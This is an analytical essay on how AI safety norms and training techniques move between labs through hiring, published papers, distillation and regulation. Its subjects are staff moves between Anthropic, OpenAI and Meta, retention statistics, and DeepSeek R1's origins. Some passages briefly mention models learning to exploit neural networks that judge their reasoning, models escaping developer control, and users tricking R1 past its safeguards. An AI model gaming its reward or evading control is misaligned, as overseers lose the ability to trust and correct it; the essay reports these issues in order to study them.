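Published documents could explain much of the framework too. OpenAI uses the word "Preparedness" in the title of its own safety framework, and Meta now promises a "model spec", the name OpenAI gave in 2024 to its public description of how its models should behave. California's law explains other additions. Besides requiring frameworks and reports, it covers the danger of a model escaping its developer's control and the risks of models used only internally, and it requires large developers to let staff raise concerns anonymously. Meta's new rules cover all of these. The promise of a model spec is better evidence of a norm, because the law doesn't require one.

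The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Meta fourth, up from sixth, and xAI seventh, down from fourth. Mistral, a European developer with few ties to OpenAI, came last. These rankings give mixed support to the idea that safety norms spread mainly through former OpenAI and Anthropic staff. Mistral's position fits the idea, but xAI also got a failing grade despite having two co-founders from OpenAI, and Meta rose with people from Scale AI in charge of safety.

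## Departures from Anthropic and the balance of movement between labs

OpenAI has supplied far more staff and founders to rival developers than Anthropic has. Seven of the eleven recruits whom Mark Zuckerberg introduced at Meta in June 2025 came from OpenAI, and one came from Anthropic. Former OpenAI staff helped start Covariant, Adept, Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Among the founders of the other five firms, only John Schulman had worked at Anthropic, where he stayed briefly before co-founding Thinking Machines Lab.

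When ChatGPT was new and OpenAI had only 375 full-time staff, Victor and Holmes's *OpenAI Is Making Headlines. It’s Also Seeding Talent Across Silicon Valley* described former OpenAI employees in top jobs at other AI firms. The Information later reported that many researchers had left OpenAI, Google and Meta to start research companies, while Anthropic had lost relatively few.

OpenAI is five years older, though, so its staff have had more time to leave. When OpenAI was nearly six years old, in late 2021, its former staff had started only two of the six firms, Covariant and Anthropic. By November 2026, when Anthropic was about the same age, its former staff had also started at least two firms, Mirendil and Humans&. Andi Peng co-founded Humans& in 2025 with people from xAI and Google.

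However, Anthropic is much bigger than OpenAI was at that age. It had 4,155 employees by February 2026, according to Guo, Ao and colleagues, about 11 times as many as OpenAI had just after ChatGPT came out. Investors were also far more willing to back new AI firms by then. Many of Anthropic's employees had joined too recently to lead a new lab, or worked in jobs such as sales, but its staff have still probably been less inclined to found rivals than OpenAI's were. Neither Mirendil nor Humans& has affected the industry nearly as much as Anthropic has.

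### Who left Anthropic, and why

Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025, after about a year there, and founded Mirendil. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no product when it announced $200 million in funding at a $1 billion valuation in June 2026. The founders want to sell a system that does an AI researcher's job. It would design experiments, search for good training settings, evaluate the resulting models and run the next round of training. A university biology lab could then build its own model without hiring a machine-learning team.

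Dina notes that the biggest labs already use AI in this way but forbid outsiders to do the same with their models. Mirendil therefore resembles Conner Peripherals, whose founders sold a disk drive that their old employers had decided not to sell. It could also spread an ability that Anthropic considers dangerous. But Neyshabur probably learned more at Google than at Anthropic, since he had spent more than five years at Google's parent company, Alphabet, where he co-led research on reasoning for Gemini.

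Dylan Scandinaro's departure matters most for norms. He worked on safety at Anthropic and left in February 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, in charge of its work on catastrophic risks. OpenAI had moved Aleksander Madry out of that post in 2024 to work on AI reasoning, and in December 2025 it advertised the job at up to $555,000 a year, Fortune (2025) reported.

Scandinaro didn't criticize Anthropic when he left. He wrote that AI could do "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was little time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Kraatz and Moore's study of college presidents suggests that people who take charge are most likely to bring norms with them. If OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities have come to resemble Anthropic's since February 2026, Scandinaro may be part of the reason.

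Several product staff left Anthropic shortly before its shares began trading in November 2026. Now Finance's *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI* reported three important departures in less than two weeks. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, left on October 24 and announced a month later that he had joined OpenAI, according to Sina's *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026). Anthony Morris, who created Claude Code's desktop version, also left.

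Cat Wu, who led the Claude Code product, went to OpenAI to help manage its main products. She praised OpenAI for showing that scaling works and for bringing AI to more than a billion people, which are reasons to prefer its strategy. The knowledge she can bring is mostly about which products programmers want, though OpenAI could already learn a good deal about that from Claude Code's customers.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over safety in September 2026 and quit the industry rather than join a rival. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then, from earlier in 2026, at Anthropic, where he hoped to find more caution. When he quit, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026)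 reported that Anthropic had by then removed its pledge to halt development if it couldn't control its models' risks. Coxon is a single case, but his path suggests that some researchers choose Anthropic for its norms and leave when they stop believing in them.

At least eight people left Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 to found or join other developers, including Joel Pobar, who returned to Meta, and Schulman. That is very few compared with OpenAI, which lost 20 people to the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab alone. But reporters mostly write about well-known people, and many engineers change jobs unannounced. Two companies that collect career data have tried to count everyone.

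### Eight engineers to one

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to study movement between AI labs. It found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

SignalFire's wording doesn't make clear whether it compared numbers of people or each engineer's chance of moving. The two comparisons give different results because the labs were different sizes. Suppose OpenAI has 2,000 engineers and Anthropic has 500, and in one year 80 engineers move from OpenAI to Anthropic and 10 move the other way. Eight times as many people have moved to Anthropic, but the 80 are 4% of OpenAI's engineers and the 10 are 2% of Anthropic's, so an engineer at OpenAI was only twice as likely to switch.

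If SignalFire did compare each engineer's chance of moving, the movement was even more one-sided than it sounds. In the same example, an eightfold difference in those chances would mean that 32 people went to Anthropic for every one who went to OpenAI.

The number of jobs on offer also matters, because a lab that is growing quickly hires from everywhere, whatever people think of its values. SignalFire expected some of the imbalance with DeepMind because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that DeepMind has also made some researchers wait six to 12 months on full pay before joining a competitor. California's ban on non-competes generally prevents OpenAI and Anthropic from doing the same there.

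SignalFire also found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic would have lost about 11% of these recruits a year and OpenAI about 18%. That difference is far smaller than the eight-to-one ratio suggests.

Anthropic's 80% retention rate covers people who joined by early 2023, when the company was small and had barely begun to sell Claude. People who join such a company are probably more committed to its mission than those who join later. The rate is also less certain because the group was small. Among 100 recruits, Anthropic's lead over DeepMind would amount to two people, and its lead over OpenAI to 13. OpenAI's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman also fell within the period SignalFire studied, and may have made its retention look worse than usual.

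### Why hiring ratios mislead

Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at 10 companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired three. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly two in the third quarter of 2026.

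These ratios depend heavily on how fast each lab is growing, so they are not a reliable measure of loyalty. Suppose two labs each start the year with 1,000 researchers and each lose 100 of them, so that researchers are equally likely to leave either lab. The first lab hires 1,100 people and doubles in size, which is 11 hires per departure. The second hires 300 and grows by 20%, which is three hires per departure.

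Growth can be taken out of the ratio with a little algebra. If a lab makes *r* hires for each departure, its growth is *r* − 1 times its departures. So if it grows by *g*, measured as a share of its staff at the start of the year, the share who leave is:

departures = g / (r − 1)

Zeki found that research and engineering staff grew by an average of about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. Dividing 152% by 21 gives departures of about 7% a year at Anthropic, and dividing 97% by 4.7 gives about 21% at OpenAI. OpenAI would be losing people about three times as fast as Anthropic.

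This is only an illustration, because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025 alone. If OpenAI grew by 50% in 2025 and Anthropic by 200%, the same ratios would give departures of about 11% and 10%, and the difference would almost vanish.

SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) fits badly with Zeki's figures. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each added engineers two to three times as fast as they lost them. If Anthropic had made only three hires per departure while growing by 152%, it would have lost the equivalent of 76% of its starting staff in a year. That is very hard to believe of a company that kept 80% of its recruits for two years. SignalFire counted many kinds of engineer and Zeki counted a narrower group, but this hardly seems enough to explain the gap.

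| | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Hires per departure (Zeki) | 22 in 2025 | 5.7 in 2025 | About 2 in mid-2026 | 3 in 2025 |
| Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | 152% | 97% | 27% | |

The retention figures are the best evidence because growth affects them least, and they show that Anthropic has kept employees somewhat better than OpenAI has. The size of the difference in 2026 is unknown.

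Neither company separated safety researchers from the rest. Zeki also left out managers and executives, who have the most power to change a firm's norms, and its definition would probably exclude Wu and Jan Leike. A lab could therefore lose most of its safety leaders in a year without its ratio changing much.

### Safety staff who went to Anthropic

Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 probably did more than any other to shift safety expertise between the two labs. Within two weeks of leaving OpenAI's Superalignment team, he joined Anthropic to run a team with many of the same aims.

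One of those aims was to find out whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. In a 2023 experiment, the Superalignment team had trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. Many of the answers were wrong, yet GPT-4 performed much better than the weaker model. The team meant the experiment as a small-scale version of people supervising AI smarter than they are. Leike also wanted to build AI systems that could do alignment research themselves, which had been Superalignment's central goal.

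OpenAI still had the technique, since it had published the experiment, but it lost someone who could decide what to try next and argue with other executives for the computing power to do it. Anthropic gained a leader for a line of research that OpenAI had stopped treating as a separate priority.

Andrea Vallone followed in January 2026 and went to work under Leike. At OpenAI she had led research on how ChatGPT should respond to people who seem distressed or are becoming emotionally dependent on it. She had also worked on rule-based rewards, a method in which one model grades another's answers against written rules. Anthropic had little need for that method because it already had Constitutional AI.

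Her experience was probably worth more. Far more people used ChatGPT than Claude, so OpenAI's staff had seen many more conversations go wrong, including in ways too rare to show up in a small test. A paper can state a rule for handling such conversations, but someone who has tried several rules will know which failed and how. OpenAI may miss this tacit knowledge about safety as much as it would miss knowledge about training.

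In July 2026, OpenAI said that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave later that month. Chang (2026) noted in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI staff had already moved to Anthropic.

Anthropic accounted for only some of OpenAI's departures. In May 2024 OpenAI set up a committee to advise its board on safety and security, whose members included Madry, Schulman and Lilian Weng. By the end of the year Madry had changed roles and the other two had left, but only Schulman had gone to Anthropic. Researchers at OpenAI also had grievances other than safety. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* describes researchers who doubted the future of long-term work there because their projects had to compete with ChatGPT for computing power and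 approval.

### Would OpenAI have kept them without Anthropic?

When a careful researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the gap between the two labs' safety work can widen without the industry as a whole becoming more careful. How much Anthropic adds depends on what people like Leike would have done if it hadn't existed. Leike announced his resignation before he announced a new job, and news of Vallone's departure from OpenAI came weeks before she joined Anthropic. Both might have left anyway, for Google DeepMind, a university or a nonprofit, in which case Anthropic at least kept them working on frontier models. But they could also have arranged their new jobs privately before resigning.

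Anthropic may also affect the people who stay at OpenAI. A worried employee who can easily move to a lab that seems safer has less reason to remain and argue, and each exit leaves the others with fewer allies. But the threat of leaving gives safety staff some bargaining power. OpenAI's managers might give them more computing power to keep them, or look for a well-regarded replacement. OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic, which fits the second possibility, although it may simply have needed someone for a job it found hard to fill.

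Anthropic's influence on other rivals is somewhat easier to judge than OpenAI's, because few former Anthropic staff shaped xAI, Safe Superintelligence or Meta. Those firms' conduct therefore owes little to people Anthropic trained, though they may still have copied its published policies.

### Recruits who come for the money

Anthropic now hires from across the industry. According to Zeki, a quarter of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists recruits including a co-founder of OpenAI, a co-founder of xAI and the president of Microsoft's AI platform. Anthropic was then worth nearly $1 trillion and preparing to go public.

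Some of these people may have come mainly for the shares. An unnamed source told Axios that Dario Amodei has expressed concern about recruits who join for the money rather than the mission. Some researchers also think they have only a few years to earn very high pay, because AI may soon do much of their work.

Anthropic's growth makes Amodei's worry more serious. If its research staff grew by 152% in a year and 7% of the original staff left, a group of 100 would become 252, of whom 159, or about 63%, would have been there for less than a year. Most employees could then have only read about practices that everybody took for granted when the company was small.

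Outsiders can't assume that someone who leaves Anthropic in 2027 will carry the norms its founders had in 2021, although people who join for money can still do careful work and Anthropic can teach newcomers its rules.

Going public could also end Anthropic's long run of keeping its staff. On the day trading began, Palazzolo observed in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many employees were about to become millionaires, and some perhaps billionaires. Those who had stayed for the money would have less reason to remain once they could sell their shares, and the richest could fund a new lab's early work themselves.

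## What the hires changed and what rivals would have learned anyway

Rivals would have learned a good deal from OpenAI and Anthropic even if nobody had left. Both labs publish papers, sell access to their models, and buy from suppliers that also serve their competitors. If rivals would have got the same ideas in these ways at about the same time, the departures mattered much less than one would expect from the number of people who left.

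### Ideas that spread without anyone changing jobs

Rivals can learn about a lab's methods without hiring its researchers, most obviously by reading its papers. OpenAI described PPO, its scaling laws and InstructGPT in enough detail for others to build on them. Competitors can also study what a released model does well and try to work out how.

A developer can learn even more through distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers and training its own model on them. Epoch AI calculates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, needed only about 4 billion tokens of its R1 model's output to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. A model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies,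 including DeepSeek, of distilling Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

Suppliers and investors can learn about several labs' work at once. Fletcher and Khan point out that Scale AI supplied data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the same time, until Meta bought a stake in it. Its staff could presumably tell what kinds of training tasks each lab was ordering. Nvidia looked at Safe Superintelligence's research before investing, and it sells chips to most of that company's rivals. There is no public evidence that either Scale AI or Nvidia passed on a secret.

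Ideas also spread through conversation. RAND, a research organization, notes that insights about algorithms are harder to protect than a model's parameters, because they exist in documents, messages and people's heads and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that a spy could learn AI companies' secrets just by going to parties in San Francisco or looking through office windows. He was arguing for much tighter security, so he may have exaggerated. Gossip also depends partly on earlier job moves, since former colleagues are more likely than strangers to talk to each other.

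### Who built R1

DeepSeek's R1 is the best test of whether a rival needs to hire from OpenAI. DeepSeek published this reasoning model in January 2025. In the company's own tests, it beat OpenAI's o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. DeepSeek had released a preview in November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers, using OpenAlex, a catalog of academic publications. Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point, 31 of them for just a year. The American institutions include Google, Intel, and many universities, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The Hoover Institution's June 2026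 update, which covers 356 authors, had similar results. Of those with known affiliations, 53.5% had never left Chinese institutions.

This is strong evidence but not proof. OpenAlex infers careers from publications, so it would miss someone who worked at OpenAI without publishing under its name. OpenAlex's list of American institutions also includes a children's hospital and a fuel-cell company, which suggests it sometimes confuses people who share a name.

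*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the model, credits Junxiao Song with proposing the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem and with introducing automatic marking for mathematics. It credits Daya Guo and Peiyi Wang with showing that a model rewarded for correct final answers would learn to write long chains of reasoning. In their experiment, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. All three had contributed to each of the five papers that Zegart and Johnston studied, so DeepSeek hadn't brought them in to copy o1.

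The 31 people who worked on all five papers were also experienced, with a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the people listed on o1's system card. A company with weaker staff might have needed to hire someone who had done it before.

### What DeepSeek learned from OpenAI

DeepSeek still used many of OpenAI's ideas. Song's algorithm is a simplified version of PPO, and it uses a formula from a 2020 note by John Schulman to measure how far a model has drifted during training. R1 therefore shows that a capable firm can learn a lot from OpenAI without hiring from it, but not what DeepSeek would have built if OpenAI had never existed.

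DeepSeek may also have learned from OpenAI's models. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reports that OpenAI said it had proof of distillation, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, credited DeepSeek with new ideas built on other people's published work. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" of distillation but didn't describe it.

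DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge in *DeepSeek-R1* that some web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they did not deliberately add such answers in the last phase of pretraining. The base model could have picked up habits of reasoning from those pages, and reinforcement learning could then have strengthened them. But OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek couldn't simply have copied it. If DeepSeek did distill OpenAI's models, that is another way to learn from a lab without hiring its staff.

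A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* thought DeepSeek's R1 might have inspired almost all the work in 2025 that applied reinforcement learning to language models. When Meta's recruits from OpenAI arrived that summer, Meta could already learn the basic method from DeepSeek, which apparently had no former OpenAI staff.

### What papers leave out

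Those who think the hires mattered usually argue that papers omit the failed attempts and engineering details that a recruit would know. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a good example of how much one detail can matter. It compares DeepSeek's algorithm with PPO on mathematics problems. PPO has a setting, lambda, that controls how far back through an answer the algorithm assigns credit for the final reward. Most open-source versions of PPO set lambda to 0.95. At that value, PPO did considerably worse than DeepSeek's algorithm, but at 1.0 it did nearly as well.

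With lambda at 0.95, the direct weight of the final reward shrinks by 5% for every token between a step and the end of the answer. A step 100 tokens from the end gets 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of the full weight. For the rest, PPO relies on a second network's estimates of the final reward, which are poor when a model often changes its approach partway through an answer. With lambda at 1.0, every step gets the full weight.

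An engineer who already knew this could save a new employer weeks of experiments, while a team that didn't might wrongly conclude that PPO was no good for reasoning. But as far as anyone knows, DeepSeek worked it out without such an engineer, and then published it. It also reported that models learn to exploit neural networks used to judge their reasoning, a kind of failure that papers supposedly leave out. Disclosures like these make future recruits from OpenAI a little less valuable.

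Other evidence suggests that followers still have much to work out themselves. Epoch AI found that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. Some of those experiments may test new ideas, but so much experimentation would be hard to explain if papers and released models contained everything the developers needed.

Epoch AI also describes how a small academic team tried to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, when only an outline of the design was public. Working from that outline, the team built a system within seven months that scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Either the missing details or the team's smaller computing budget could explain the gap.

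A recruit can also bring confidence that an approach will work. Sam Altman wrote that it is "(relatively) easy to copy" something you know works, in a post quoted by the newsletter International Intrigue. But once a lab publicly demonstrates its results, every rival gains this confidence. A recruit's assurance is therefore most useful before then, as it would have been from anyone who left OpenAI while o1 was still secret.

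Epoch AI reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Even if true, the rumor is weak evidence that hires don't matter, because Jan Leike and Schulman had both joined Anthropic from OpenAI in the four months before the announcement. They could have helped Anthropic choose what to try without revealing anything confidential.

### How long a secret lasts

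In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck, who works at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, guessed that a job at a leading lab would teach him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Staff he asked at AI companies gave similar estimates. A typical outsider would probably gain more, since Buck already talks often with people at these labs. He valued information by how much it would help make AI safe, so his figure isn't a direct estimate of a lab's technical lead.

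Some secrets have lasted much longer. By Buck's account, OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining about seven months before releasing the model, and it kept the work behind o1 secret for ten months, from at least November 2023. DeepSeek published its method four months later. Someone who left OpenAI in November 2023 with full knowledge of the o1 work would have been about 14 months ahead of the public. Ilya Sutskever, who left in May 2024, would have been about eight months ahead.

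Labs can also reach the same result independently. The Chinchilla scaling laws were DeepMind's correction to OpenAI's advice on training data. Buck writes that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about them before DeepMind published them. A rival that hired from any of the three labs could have learned about them, and an outsider might then have credited the wrong lab.

RAND estimates that better algorithms have about the same effect each year as tripling computing power. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. By a rough calculation, recruits who brought four months of general progress would make a firm's hardware about 1.44 times as effective (3^(4/12)). That would help a firm that is slightly behind, but it is much too small a gain to make up for a tenfold shortage of hardware. Anthropic spent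 more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) also found that computing power matters more than secrets at the frontier. They studied 809 models released from 2022 to 2025 and separated the effects of computing power, general progress over time, and each developer's own efficiency. Computing power explained 80–90% of the differences in performance among the best models. Technique mattered more among weaker models, as Song, Almeida and Wu's study of engineers would suggest.

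But this method can't show how a technique spread. If recruits carried an idea from OpenAI to every other lab, the analysis would count it as general progress, just as it would if everyone had read the same paper. The analysis suggests that no frontier developer has much of a private advantage left, and hiring may be part of the reason. Hiring may also have helped narrow the gap between American and Chinese systems, which Abiri reports fell from nine to two percent in 13 months.

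### How safety frameworks spread

Norms are easier to trace than techniques because companies publish dated safety frameworks. Anthropic released the first one in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals, the testing arm of the nonprofit that Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. Some of the thinking behind it therefore came from outside the company, though from a group whose founder had worked with Anthropic's founders.

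The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI issued its first framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, a few days before the next summit, in Seoul. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks in time for a third summit in February 2025. Meta published its first one that month, and xAI published a draft.

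Hires from Anthropic explain very little of this. Dylan Scandinaro, the best-known safety specialist to move from Anthropic to OpenAI, arrived more than two years after OpenAI's first framework. DeepMind was losing far more engineers to Anthropic than it gained. Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates also signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks, and neither is known for recruiting from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's example and public promises seem to explain most of it, and California's law added pressure later. Buck notes that the law also requires companies to report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally.

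Similarly, DeepSeek did not need to hire anyone from OpenAI to start reporting safety tests. The revised R1 paper includes a safety report that covers harmful requests in several languages and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. DeepSeek acknowledges that people can trick R1 into giving dangerous advice, and rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. The paper was peer reviewed, so the referees may have asked for some of this. Reporting test results is also an easier norm to adopt than promising in advance to act on them.

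How a company applies its framework may depend much more on its staff. Buck thinks the most important things insiders know are how labs train models to behave well, which problems come up, and how the labs fix them. For example, he says the public knows very little about how the leading companies shape a model's character. He considers algorithmic secrets less important, partly because people can learn so much from open-weight models.

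If he is right, rivals may depend on recruits more for practical safety work than for the techniques that make models powerful. The judgment of someone like Andrea Vallone is much harder to copy than the text of a framework.

### Who leaves, and what they take with them

Researchers' reasons for leaving affect what they take with them. Someone who resigns because a lab is careless is likely to bring high standards to the next employer, and the old lab loses someone who would have argued for those standards. Someone who leaves for money or more freedom may bring only technique. When a rival hires the first kind of researcher, it becomes safer and the old lab becomes less safe, which narrows the gap in safety between them.

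Fletcher and Khan describe this kind of sorting when they claim that OpenAI loses its safety-minded researchers and keeps its commercially minded ones. But they don't count departures by motive, and the known cases are mixed. Vallone and Leike fit the pattern equally well, but Scandinaro and Lilian Weng chose to go to OpenAI.

The pattern Fletcher and Khan describe fits worst at Meta. If it held there, the seven people from OpenAI in Mark Zuckerberg's first announcement, whose skills were commercially valuable, would have stayed at OpenAI or gone back, but most of them seem to have remained at Meta. OpenAI has lost both commercially valuable and safety-minded people, and the safety-minded ones may attract more attention because some of them explain publicly why they left.

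An outsider who assumes that researchers are safety-minded because they joined Anthropic is also reasoning in a circle, since Anthropic will then always seem to attract safety-minded people. A fair test would classify researchers by what they worked on or said before they moved. Even that would miss mixed motives, because someone can worry about safety and also want a much larger salary.

Safety tests spread through papers, just as training methods do. Meta used a test that Anthropic had published to check Muse Spark, and Thinking Machines Lab followed OpenAI's published method for measuring how dangerous Inkling could become. Fletcher and Khan therefore seem too pessimistic when they conclude that safety findings from Anthropic or Thinking Machines Lab will have limited direct effect on OpenAI's models. If OpenAI ignores a published finding from Anthropic, that is probably because its managers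 don't want to act on it.

### Three checks

Before giving a recruit credit for a change at a rival, an outsider can check three things:

- **Timing.** The change should come after the recruit arrives, and soon enough for them to have influenced it.
- **Specificity.** It should resemble something particular that the recruit did before, preferably something that their old lab had not published.
- **Absence elsewhere.** Similar firms that didn't hire from the lab should lack it.

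Here is how four of the changes at Meta and Thinking Machines Lab do:

| Change | Timing | Specificity | Absence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta trains models to reason | Passes | Weak: the basic method was public | Fails: DeepSeek did it first |
| Meta teaches Muse Spark the reasons behind its safety rules | Passes | Fair: three recruits had co-written a paper on a similar method | Unclear |
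| Thinking Machines Lab rewards Inkling for admitting ignorance | Passes | Fair: Schulman had proposed this in a public lecture | Unclear |
| Meta publishes its first safety framework | Fails: it came before the recruits | Fails | Fails: Naver and G42 did it too |

None of the four clearly passes all three, but the recruits may still have sped up changes that would have happened anyway.

Specificity is hard to check because the best evidence is usually secret. If a recruit brought an unpublished training trick to a rival, neither company would have much reason to announce it. The third check has also become harder to use because so few firms are really independent. Even Mistral is less independent than its founders' careers suggest, since Epoch AI names it as a company that researchers have joined from OpenAI. DeepSeek is more independent, but it operates under Chinese law and with less computing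 power, and either could explain a difference in its safety practice.

### How recruits change the comparison

Suppose an outsider scores a lab 8 out of 10 for safety practice and a rival 5, a gap of three points. Some of the rival's staff came from the lab, and the outsider wants to know how the two would compare without them. The correction is simple:

gap without the recruits = observed gap + points the recruits added to the rival

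An outsider may see that the lab the researchers left scores 8 and the rival that hired them scores 5, but those scores don't show whether the hires helped the rival. If it would have scored 4 without them, they raised its score by one point and narrowed the gap from four points to three. If it would have scored 6, they lowered its score by one point, perhaps because they brought technique without caution, and widened the gap from two points to three.

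The lab's own score may need correcting too. Suppose the recruits raised the rival's score from 4 to 5, and the lab would have scored 9 instead of 8 if they had stayed. Without the move, the gap would have been five points instead of three.

The answer also changes over time if the rival would have learned the same things anyway. Suppose the recruits' extra point comes from a safety test they brought with them. Their old lab publishes the test four months later, and the rival would have adopted it then. The recruits therefore raised the rival's score by one point for four months, which averages to a third of a point over the first year. After that, the rival's score is the same as it would have been without them. Their old lab still makes a difference, because without it the test might never have existed.
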